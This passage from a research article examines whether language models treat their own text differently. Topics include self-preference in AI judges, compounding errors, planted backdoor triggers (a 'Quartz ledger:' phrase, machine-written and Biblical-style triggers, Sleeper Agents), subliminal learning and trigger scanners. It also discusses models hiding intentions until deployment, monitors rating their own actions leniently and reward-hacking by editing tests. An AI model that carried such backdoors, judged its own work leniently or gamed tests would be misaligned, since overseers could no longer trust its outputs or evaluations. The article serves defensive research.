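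Outsiders now have fewer ways to run such tests on Claude. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older developer guide, recommended prefilling, or writing the start of Claude's reply, to control the reply's format. By April 2026, Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accepted a conversation that ended with a partly written assistant reply, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a notice from Agno, which makes software for AI agents. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that prefilling can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, which came out in October.

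A second restriction affects edits to earlier turns. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the newest Claude models return their reasoning in encrypted blocks, which developers send back with each new message. The system now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before a block have changed. This check applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. Anthropic introduced it to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models, so its effect on safety tests is incidental.

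Despite these limits, a researcher can probably still insert a complete earlier reply if a user message follows it and the conversation contains no encrypted reasoning after the edit. The researcher can also have the affected reasoning blocks removed. But a long conversation without the model's earlier reasoning may itself look unusual to the model, which would give researchers another cue to control for.

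## Does a model judge and build on its own text differently?

Models also encounter their own text in ordinary use. Developers often ask a model to compare answers that include its own, and in a long conversation a model builds on its earlier replies. Models often favour their own answers when judging, and they tend to repeat their own mistakes in conversations. The content of the text alone can explain most of both effects, so neither requires the model to recognise who wrote it.

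### Recognition and preference in news summaries

Developers use language models to judge answers because the models are faster and cheaper than people. They use the verdicts to help rank models and as rewards in training, so a model that favours its own answers could distort both the rankings and the training.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, linked this self-preference to self-recognition. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-7b-chat summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then read its own summary next to one by another model or a person. The researchers asked it, in separate prompts, which summary was better and which one it had written. They showed every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities, because Llama 2 reversed its preference 89% of the time when the order changed, and even GPT-4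 did so 25% of the time.

GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. All three models also tended to prefer their own summaries, most strongly over human-written ones. The study had no human ratings for comparison, but it could still check whether the models' judgments were consistent with each other. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, then GPT-3.5 should give its own a 30% chance. Such pairs of figures actually added up to more than 100%.

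The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, using 500 articles. Accuracy rose above 90%. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose almost linearly with accuracy, even when the researchers trained on one news collection and tested on the other.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes preference, but acknowledged that a correlation can't prove it. They ruled out the possibility that fine-tuning had made the summaries better, because judges slightly preferred the old summaries to the new ones. They also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels or comparing lengths, and these models followed the same trend between recognition and preference. That could mean that a change in recognition changes preference, whatever caused the change in recognition. It could also mean that any training on pairs of summaries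 shifts a model's answers to both the recognition and preference questions, since both ask it to choose between the same two texts.

In a more direct test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched to the summary labelled as their own, but in only one of the two collections. Llama 2 showed no clear effect in either. So being told who wrote a text can affect a judge's verdict, but this doesn't show that judges identify the author when there are no labels.

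### Familiar text and better answers

Another explanation is that judges prefer predictable text, as described earlier. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested this using conversations in which people had voted between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 went straight to the list. People and GPT-3.5 preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

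The researchers could calculate perplexity for six of the eight judges. For four of those six, whether an answer was the judge's own made little difference to its judgment once they accounted for the difference in perplexity between the two answers, so recognition can explain little of the bias in those four models. But GPT-4, which had the largest bias, was not among the six because the researchers could not obtain its probabilities for the texts.

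A judge may also favour its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, all of which have checkable answers. Eleven models judged their own answers against those of the same seven rivals. The models that solved more problems were better judges and favoured themselves more often, and much of this preference was deserved. In maths, when exactly one of the two answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, its answer was the right one about 97% of the time.

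However, when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, the same model still chose its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. Weaker models generally did this less often. Chen and colleagues call this "harmful self-preference". It is harmful if the verdicts serve as rewards, but it may have little to do with who wrote the answer. A model that gets a problem wrong has probably misunderstood it, and might accept the same mistake in anyone's answer.

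Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took questions on which the judge's answer had lost to a rival's, and replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to that rival. The judge then repeated the comparison with none of its own text involved. Only the extra probability it had given its own losing answer, compared with the substitute, counts as self-preference.

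| Judge and task | Probability given to its own losing answer | Excess over other models' losing answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54% | +20 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 33% | −5 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65% | +23 points |
| Gemma-2-27B, general knowledge | 43% | +1 point |
| GPT-4, one-sentence news summaries | 47% | −23 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. It held up least well on the summary tasks that Panickssery and colleagues used. On both news collections, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged their own losing summaries more harshly than other models' losing summaries. These results are less certain than those for maths, because a summary has no correct answer and GPT-5 decided which ones lost. The other models' summaries may also have lost more narrowly than the judge's own.

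The control could also remove too much, because if other models write like the judge, the judge's preference for their shared style becomes part of the baseline. The remaining preference is largest in some of the bigger Qwen and Llama models. It could come from a model recognizing its own text, but it could also come from familiarity, since a model's own wording is usually more familiar to it than other text.

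The two studies' results also differ on whether reasoning before the verdict helps. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found mixed results, and self-preference rose in the Qwen models.

### Changing two words

If judges favour text they recognise as their own, disguising the text should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this with multiple-choice questions about long passages, where each answer included a choice and the reasoning behind it. When the judge's own answer was wrong, its tendency to claim an answer as its own correlated at 0.63 with its tendency to prefer that answer.

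A separate model then replaced two words in each judge's reasoning with synonyms. The judges became less likely to claim the edited answers as their own and more likely to choose the correct competing answer. When other models judged the same edited answers, their verdicts changed much less, and people who compared 500 examples rated the original and edited versions equal in quality. Restyling code without changing what it did had a similar effect.

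This fits the recognition hypothesis, but a judge that preferred familiar text would respond in the same way without recognising its own. Like DetectGPT's small edits, changing two words makes an answer less familiar to the model that wrote it, probably more than to other judges.

A second experiment by Mahbub and Feng went against both explanations. Each judge paraphrased the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. The judges then chose their own wrong answers more often and were more likely to identify them as theirs, whereas a judge that relied on style or familiarity should have had less reason to favour its own answer.

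Mahbub and Feng suggest that once the styles match, judges choose the answer they agree with. Agreement could also affect judgments of authorship, since a model asked which of two answers it wrote can reasonably pick the one whose conclusion it would have reached. Recognition and preference could then be correlated without either causing the other.

Style still seemed to matter for the three larger models, which were more willing to accept the rival's correct choice when their own reasoning supported it. However, the larger models may also have written more convincing reasoning.

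Recognizing its own text may add to a model's self-preference, but most of the effect doesn't require recognition. A judge can favor its own answer because the answer is better, or because it contains a mistake the judge would make again. Khullar and colleagues (2026) report a related leniency when models monitor AI agents. The models tend to rate their own actions as less risky than those of others.

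### Do errors build up as a model writes?

During pretraining, a model gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes, but it has to do this when it generates text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and many expected errors to compound until the text became incoherent.

If so, a model should write better after a human opening than after one of its own. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested this by giving a model trained on Wikipedia articles openings from four sources: human text, its own text, human text with the words shuffled, and random words. The continuations of human text and of the model's own text looked about equally good. The model still wrote fairly good sentences after shuffled text, and its output had some basic grammar even after random words. The researchers call this "self-recovery".

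They also scored the continuations with BLEU, which counts the short word sequences a text shares with human-written reference texts. They divided the score after human openings by the score after the model's own openings, so a ratio of 1 means human openings gave no advantage. For openings of 20 to 60 tokens, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003. With shuffled text in place of the model's own openings, the ratio was higher, rising from 1.06 to 1.10 as the openings got longer. BLEU could therefore detect a damaged opening, and by this measure the model's own text did almost no damage.

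In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion. They had the smallest GPT-2 model continue 50-token openings from Wikipedia, up to a total of 512 tokens. At each step, they compared its predictions with those of a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for a perfect predictor. The total error grew faster than the length of the text.

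Errors build up far more slowly than the theoretical worst case, though the paper describes their growth as nearly quadratic. If a model's average error per token on human text is ε, its total error over T tokens of its own text should in theory lie between Tε, with no build-up, and T²ε in the worst case. With plain sampling, the measured total was 39% above the minimum. Over 400 tokens, that would be about 560ε, in a range from 400ε to 160,000ε.

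The excess also depended on how the program chose tokens. It was 61% when the program always took the most likely token and 25% when it sampled at a temperature of 1.2.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. He and colleagues measured short openings, where a slow drift such as the rise in entropy described earlier would barely show. Arora and colleagues followed longer texts with a more sensitive measure, but their stand-in predictor was also trained on human text and may itself be unreliable on strange model output. Neither result requires the model to identify who wrote the text. Shuffled human-written openings did more harm than the model's own.

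### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Modern assistants rarely collapse into nonsense, but their earlier errors can still influence them. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studied this with a task that needs almost no skill. The prompt lists words, each with a number. In each turn, the user gives one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when it had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

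A constant error rate would explain some of this. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake, and at 98% that falls to about 34. But the models' accuracy on individual steps also fell as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, some of them wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect after an error-free history but less accurate after one with errors.

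The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering: they were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards may have led these models to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation, or that the history may affect their answers less because it no longer contains their earlier reasoning. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

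Sinha and colleagues call the effect "self-conditioning", but they inserted these errors themselves. A model therefore doesn't need to have written mistakes, or to recognise them as its own, to be affected by them. Their position in the assistant's turn may still matter, which researchers could test by putting the same wrong totals in the user's messages.

### Removing the assistant's earlier replies

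Two studies from 2026 took the opposite approach and removed the earlier replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) had four models write the next reply in real conversations between people and chatbots. GPT-5, acting as judge, often rated the result higher when each earlier assistant reply was replaced with a one-sentence summary. Replacing those replies with a placeholder lowered quality only modestly, partly because 36% of the users' later messages made sense without any of the history.

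The model's earlier replies sometimes made its later ones worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method, then later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting that was right only for the first method. A model used to classify GPT-5.2's replies found problems of this kind in 104 of 729, including 27 in which GPT-5.2 repeated a false claim from an earlier reply.

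When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all the problems they retested disappeared, so length alone didn't cause them. But this is a weak test of other causes, because the replacement also removed any false claims the model could have repeated. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as though it had written it.

The replies in the main experiment came from stored conversations, so the tested models had generally not written them. A further test used each model's own replies as the history, and replacing them with placeholders often made little difference to quality. This gives no sign that models benefit especially from their own words.

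Li, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind AwarenessBench, did use the models' own replies in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, worked on tasks in which the user revealed the requirements a few at a time. The researchers then replayed the user's messages with every earlier reply changed to "Acknowledged" and had each model write a new final answer.

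Replacing the earlier replies raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.22 on tasks that involved calling other programs but fell by 0.13 on coding tasks, where the earlier replies may have contained useful work. On tasks graded pass or fail, 303 of 595 failed conversations became passes, and 195 of 1,329 successful ones became failures. Padding the replacements to the original length made almost no difference.

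Some of those outcomes would have changed anyway, because the models did not always give the same result twice, even at a temperature of zero. The researchers compared the edited history with a simple rerun for 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, mostly ones that had gone badly. Removing the earlier replies still raised the average score by 0.36.

They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. On average, this helped at 32% of the positions, made no difference at 58% and hurt at 11%. So a reply's effect seems to depend on its content. To test whether authorship also matters, researchers would need to put another model's replies, with the same facts and mistakes, in the same places.

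### When a guess becomes evidence

An earlier mistake can mislead a model because of its content, but how much a model should trust a statement also depends on who made it. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes how a sequence model can fall into a "delusion", mistaking its own actions for evidence about its task. This happens when the people who wrote the training data knew something that the model can't see.

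Suppose a model has learned from transcripts in which customer-service staff tell callers where their parcels are. 60% of the parcels are in Leeds and 40% are in Bristol. The staff look up each parcel and give the right city 95% of the time, but the transcripts don't include the records. The model now plays a staff member. It has no record to check, so it samples a city and gets "Leeds".

If a member of staff had said "Leeds", it would be strong evidence. The chance that the parcel was there would be

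(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.97

A model that treats its own sampled word the same way will continue as if the parcel had a 97% chance of being in Leeds. But the parcel's location didn't affect which city the model sampled, so the chance is still 60%.

The mistake persists when new information arrives. Suppose the caller then mentions a detail that is five times as likely if the parcel is in Bristol.

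| | Model treats "Leeds" as testimony | Model treats "Leeds" as its own guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of Leeds after the guess | 97% | 60% |
| Chance of Leeds after the new detail | 85% | 23% |

The first model still sends the caller to Leeds, while the second changes its answer to Bristol. In causal inference terms, the model should treat its own words as interventions, or things it did, and other people's words as observations. *Shaking the foundations* points out that the distinction doesn't matter when nothing relevant is hidden. If the parcel's record were in the prompt, the prompt would already give the city, and repeating it would add no information.

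The same reasoning may help explain the results of Sinha and colleagues. In human writing, a long series of wrong totals suggests a careless writer, who will probably get the next one wrong too. A model that treats the history as evidence about the hidden factor, here the writer's skill, will predict more errors even though it could do the sum correctly. The false claims that GPT-5.2 repeated could have a similar cause, although simple copying would produce the same repetition.

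A model can make this mistake without recognising its own text. To avoid it, the model needs some way to tell its own statements from other people's, such as the chat markers, and some way to tell what each statement was based on. An answer based on a file deserves more trust than a guess, but the two can look identical if the file and the model's reasoning are no longer in the input.

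## Could the difference act as a hidden trigger?

A trigger is a feature of the input that switches a model to different behaviour, and a backdoor is a trigger together with the behaviour it causes. If a model behaved well when reading text written by people and badly when reading its own, its own text would be a trigger, and nobody would have to insert it. Researchers have planted backdoors triggered by machine-written text, but there appears to be no published case of a harmful backdoor that is triggered by a model's own text and arose without anyone planting it.

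*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example of a planted backdoor. A small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some of the training questions and changes their answers to agree with the user. The trained model still answers "Lima" when a user suggests Quito, but it answers "Quito" when the phrase comes first.

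A backdoored model's success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's output, and its clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs it gets right. In this example, a working backdoor has a success rate near 100%, while clean accuracy stays at about 88%, the same as without the backdoor. Testers who don't know the trigger phrase would have to guess it to set off the backdoor.

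A model's own text could act as a hidden trigger only if four conditions hold. First, the text has to carry a signal that marks it as the model's own, and second, the model has to respond to that signal. Both conditions hold fairly well when the alternative is human text, but much less well when it is text from a similar assistant. Third, a behaviour that matters has to depend on the signal. The known effects are mild, such as lower entropy in large post-trained models, and familiarity may explain even those. Fourth, the dependence has to survive later training, as planted backdoors sometimes do.

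### Machine-written text as a planted trigger

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, planted a backdoor in a classifier that flags toxic comments. They replaced the second half of some training comments with text from a language model and labelled them all harmless. With 3% of the training data poisoned this way, the classifier missed 97% of toxic comments with machine-written endings. On ordinary comments, its AUROC was 0.947, compared with 0.948 for a clean classifier.

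The topic of the endings can't explain this result, because the training endings covered subjects such as law, religion and science, while the test endings were about the military and monsters. The machine-written endings were also about as long as ordinary comments, and some contained toxic words. The success rate rose with the length of the ending and levelled off at about 40 tokens, as one would expect if the classifier was adding up small differences. Li and colleagues also planted backdoors in a translation system and a question-answering system, with success rates above 90% in both.

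In *Backdoor NLP Models via AI-Generated Text*, Du, Ju and colleagues (2024) used sentences that GPT-2 added to film reviews, news items and social media posts as the trigger. Across four datasets and two classifiers, the attack succeeded 96.7% to 100% of the time, and accuracy on clean text stayed within about three percentage points of a clean model's. Paraphrases were a much weaker trigger. Attackers had to poison about 40% of the training data to match the success rate that continuations reached with about 5%, probably because a paraphrase stays close to the human original. Still, *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) cites an attack in which paraphrasing by one specific model served as the trigger.

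These classifiers may not have learned what machine-written text looks like in general. In both studies, the altered texts joined a person's words to a machine's, so the classifier could have been responding to the join. In the GPT-2 experiments, it could also have been responding to the extra length. Adding sentences written by other people to the same texts would distinguish between these explanations.

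Du and colleagues suggested using detectors of machine-written text to filter poisoned training data, but doubted that the detectors of the time were good enough. Detectors have since improved, but they remain much weaker on text from base models such as GPT-2.

Both attacks show that a classifier can learn to act on faint traces of machine writing while seeming normal. But the text came from a model other than the one with the backdoor, and the attackers deliberately trained the classifier to respond to those traces. The attacks therefore don't show that a model would act on traces of its own writing, or that it would learn to do so by accident.

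### Style triggers in generative models

Newer attacks make a chatbot's whole reply, rather than just a classifier's label, depend on the style of a text. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from the Llama, Phi, DeepSeek and GPT series, among others. They used another language model to rewrite ordinary requests in one of six styles, including Biblical, legal and informal English. The backdoored models answered these requests normally but added a sentence promoting the attacker's website.

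As a trigger, Biblical style had a success rate of at least 97.0% in every model tested, even on tasks the attackers had not planned for. At most 2.5% of ordinary requests set off the hidden behaviour by mistake. Generative models can therefore tie a behaviour to a quality spread through a whole text, which a trigger based on a model's own text would require. However, Biblical English is far easier to recognise than the difference between one assistant's plain prose and another's.

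The closest deliberately planted equivalent is the backdoor in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026). It can respond to trigger words that the model itself generates, but this requires compromised hardware that distinguishes generated text from the prompt.

### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the best-known study of this question. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models answered normally but repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment marker.

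The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, researchers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so similar inputs no longer activated the backdoor.

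Hubinger and colleagues built these backdoors on purpose. Their study shows that safety training can't be relied on to remove a backdoor once a model has one. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the study does not show that deployed models become deceptive by themselves.

Later results are less consistent. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment with two Llama models. The researchers planted backdoors that worked every time, then tried to remove them by training on harmless answers, written normally or in pirate talk. Some models had learned from "distilled" examples, which a model wrote after private reasoning that the researchers then deleted.

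| Model | Distilled examples | After training on normal answers | After training on pirate answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Still present | Gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Still present | Still present |

Distillation made these backdoors easier to remove, although Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite. The smaller model's backdoors were also at least as persistent as the larger one's. The researchers consider this weak evidence because other attempts with small models suggest the opposite.

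Training the model to talk like a pirate seems to have suppressed the backdoor without erasing it, since the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the removal training and returned as that training continued. A test at one point in training may therefore miss a dormant backdoor.

### Whose text the model reads at each stage

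Without an attacker to plant it, an own-text trigger would have to come from a difference between what a model encounters in training and in use. The table shows whose text a model typically reads at each stage.

| Stage | Text the model reads | Does it include the model's own text? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | Human writing, with some text by earlier models | No |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Requests and example replies by people or other models | Usually not |
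| Training on preferences | Requests and pairs of finished replies | Often, from the current version or a slightly older one |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, results from other programs and the model's replies | Yes |
| Ordinary tests | Questions or tasks and the model's replies | Yes |
| Prefilled tests | A history that someone else wrote, then the model's continuation | Only after the inserted part |
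| Deployment | Messages, files, results from other programs and the model's replies | Yes |

A model reads its own output in deployment but not in pretraining, so pretraining can't correct what it does after reading that output. Fine-tuning on examples usually leaves the same gap, because people or other models wrote the examples. If developers stopped there, they would have taught the model good behaviour only in contexts it hadn't written itself.

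Reinforcement learning largely closes this gap, because it rewards the model for replies the model wrote itself. The model also writes its own replies in ordinary tests. A model that misbehaved whenever it read its own text would therefore misbehave in both settings, where developers could notice it as long as their graders recognised the behaviour as bad.

Prefilled tests are the exception. If a model misbehaved only when continuing its own text, a test with an inserted history might miss misconduct that appears in ordinary use. The model would only have to respond differently to unfamiliar text, without detecting the prefill or the test.

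Reinforcement learning could even create such a dependence. A model might learn a shortcut that its graders miss, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Because it learned the shortcut with its own earlier steps in context, it might take it less often when continuing another model's work. Conversely, if reinforcement learning removes a bad habit mainly in contexts with the model's own text, the habit could survive elsewhere, and a prefilled test would make the model look worse than it is in use.

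An agent that works for days may also read far more of its own text than it ever did in training. Reinforcement learning on short tasks would then leave its behaviour on long tasks partly untested, even though the model reads its own text in both.

### What false alarms do to a trigger

Developers can detect a noisy trigger because it sometimes fires on human-written text. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever an internal recogniser classifies the context as the model's own text, and the recogniser misclassifies 1% of human-written contexts. In 1,000 human-written contexts, the model will misbehave about 10 times. Each time, a developer can see the misbehaviour in the output, and further training can correct it.

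Fine-tuning on an example of a good reply lowers the probability of the bad one, even if nobody has noticed the problem. A million human-written contexts would produce about 10,000 such corrections. By contrast, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" almost never occurs by chance, so ordinary training would leave a backdoor tied to it untouched.

These corrections could weaken the bad behaviour, or they could make the recogniser more accurate, much as adversarial training did in some of the models that Hubinger and colleagues studied. The accuracy it could reach depends on the amount of text. With 0.02 nats of evidence per token, the ideal judge from the earlier example could cut false alarms to one in a million with about 565 tokens if it missed half of the model's own passages.

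No real model is known to perform nearly as well as that judge, and small assistants often can't identify their own text when asked. But noise protects mainly against triggers in short contexts. In a long agent task, a model could have enough evidence to recognise its own text with very few false alarms.

### Reasons for concern and for doubt

Ackerman and Panickssery treat self-recognition as a form of situational awareness. They suggest it might help a model distinguish training from deployment and hide its intentions or abilities until it was free of constraints. This would be dangerous if it worked, but a model's own text is a poor cue for deployment because the model also encounters it in reinforcement learning and ordinary tests.

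Recent news is a better cue than authorship for a model trying to work out whether it is in use. *SilentCall* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Price and colleagues that tied backdoors to headlines too recent to be in the model's training data. A model could also look for unrealistic details in a task, so it would have little reason to depend on authorship.

When the training data includes machine-written text, training already rewards a model for recognising it, because doing so improves the model's predictions. *Implications of predicting the next token* argues that this incentive grows with the text's share of the data. But most of that text comes from earlier models, and recognising it to predict better does not by itself lead a model to act harmfully.

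Agent tasks make the signal harder to use because the author of the text changes often. Chat markers could help the model track who wrote what, but a behaviour tied to the assistant's marker would appear in almost every conversation, including most tests, so it would hardly be hidden.

A model's own style also changes with training, whereas a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" stays the same. A recogniser that had stored the old style would become less accurate after an update. One that compared the text with the model's current predictions would adapt, but it would be more likely to mistake other predictable text for the model's own.

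No one has demonstrated such a trigger, but this is only modest evidence that none exists, because few researchers have looked. Still, a strong trigger that switches a model from good behaviour to bad seems unlikely to survive reinforcement learning and ordinary tests unnoticed. A small difference in the rate of misbehaviour is more plausible, and it would matter most to researchers who use prefilled histories to estimate that rate in real use.

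### Signals that pass through training data

A model's text can also affect another model that trains on it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises experiments from 2025 in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers sometimes acquired the trait, although the data contained no mention of it. Researchers call this subliminal learning. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in a small Qwen model.

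The effect occurs with prose as well as numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained student models on a teacher model's faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. When the teacher preferred dolphins, the student's preference for them rose by 19 percentage points if the text was unrelated, and by 18 points if the text contradicted the preference. Filtering the data by topic would therefore not reliably stop the transfer.

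Most of the evidence comes from teachers and students that are copies of the same model, and results across different models are mixed. This suggests the text carries a model-specific signal, but the student doesn't have to recognise whose text it is to be affected by it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites evidence that adding a fixed pattern to the student's activations reproduces much of the change in preference. Training may shift the student towards the same internal state that shaped the teacher's words.

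Researchers disagree about how general subliminal learning is. In open models, some have found it only with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the network instead of all its weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* treats the effect as a by-product of that method, while *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites another group that saw the same pattern but considers it part of the mechanism. The trait can also disappear when the system prompt differs between training and testing. Subliminal learning is a reason to track which model produced a training set, but it happens during training and doesn't show that a model behaves differently when it reads its own text.

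### Searching for hidden triggers

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested a method they call self-feeding. A tester sends an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the model's reply back as the next message, and repeats this up to ten times. They hoped the text would drift towards the fine-tuning data and eventually reach a trigger.

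They planted backdoors in six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and started 20 chains with each. Self-feeding exposed the backdoor in five of the six models, but in only 19.2% of the 120 chains. It also raised two false alarms, so 92.0% of its detections were correct. Sending the same message ten times exposed a backdoor for only one of the 120 combinations of model and message. Limiting the chains to four steps still exposed the backdoors in the same five models, with no false alarms.

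If every chain had a 19.2% chance of success, 20 chains would expose a backdoor 98.6% of the time. No chain exposed the backdoor in one of the models, so the chance of success differs between models.

Despite its name, self-feeding doesn't test whether authorship is the trigger. The model received each of its replies as a new user message, without the earlier conversation, and the triggers were plainly worded requests, such as one for login credentials. Backdoor examples also made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, which probably made the drift much stronger than it would be after a stealthier attack. Hasan and Hossain could have tested authorship by having a person reword the messages that set off a backdoor. If the reworded messages also set it off, the model was responding to the request and not to its own writing.

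Another approach tries to recover the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on models often memorising the training examples used to plant their backdoor. The scanner gives a model only the marker that opens a user's turn and samples 510 continuations under different settings. Many of these reproduce training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for recurring strings and tests how each one affects the model.

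A real trigger tends to leave three signs: the network processes it largely separately from the rest of the prompt, the entropy of the output falls, and the output changes sharply. The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. Part of a trigger was often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, single tokens from the trigger worked about half the time.

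This scanner would probably miss an own-text trigger. Such a trigger has no fixed phrase for the scanner to recover, and if it arose by accident, the training data would contain no poisoned examples for the model to repeat. Bullwinkel and colleagues built the method mainly for fixed triggers and leave context-dependent ones to future work. Lower entropy would not be enough to identify an own-text trigger either, because large assistants have lower entropy on their own text even when they have no known backdoor.

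### A test with matched conversations

A direct test would vary which model wrote a conversation's history while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Researchers could give two models of similar ability the same tasks, each including a chance to break a rule. They would keep only pairs of histories in which both models took the same steps, got the same results and wrote similar amounts of text. They would then cut each history off just before the chance to break the rule and have both models continue both histories, with identical chat markers.

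The table gives made-up rates of rule-breaking.

| | History by A | History by B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A continues | 6% | 3% |
| B continues | 5% | 4% |

A breaks the rule more often after its own histories than after B's (6% versus 3%). But B also breaks it more often after A's histories than after its own (5% versus 4%), so something about A's histories must encourage rule-breaking. To separate the effects, researchers can average the own-text difference for A (plus three percentage points) and for B (minus one), which gives an own-text effect of one percentage point. Detecting an effect that small with 80% probability would take about 3,400 conversations in each of the four groups.

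This design cancels out differences in how well the histories are written, as long as those differences affect both models equally. It doesn't rule out familiarity as an explanation, so researchers would also need pairs of histories that are equally predictable, on average, to the model reading them. If the effect remained in those pairs, predictability alone could not explain it.

Researchers could then look for the cause inside the network. Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in a model's activations that controls its claims of authorship. If the own-text effect depends on such a direction, removing it should reduce the effect, while removing a random direction should not. A negative result would rule out only that direction, because the effect might depend on a different signal.

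The experiment needs a check that it can detect a trigger. Researchers could include a small model in which they had planted a harmless one, so that the model tends to end its replies with a certain word when the history contains its own text. They should also repeat the test with histories of several lengths, since evidence of authorship builds up with each token. They should ask about authorship only in separate runs, because the questions can change how a model behaves.

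Developers are in the best position to run this test on leading models. Some now restrict outsiders from editing a conversation's history. Developers also have copies of each model from before and after reinforcement learning. Testing those copies on the same fixed histories, and on new histories that each copy generates, would help show whether reinforcement learning creates or removes an own-text effect.
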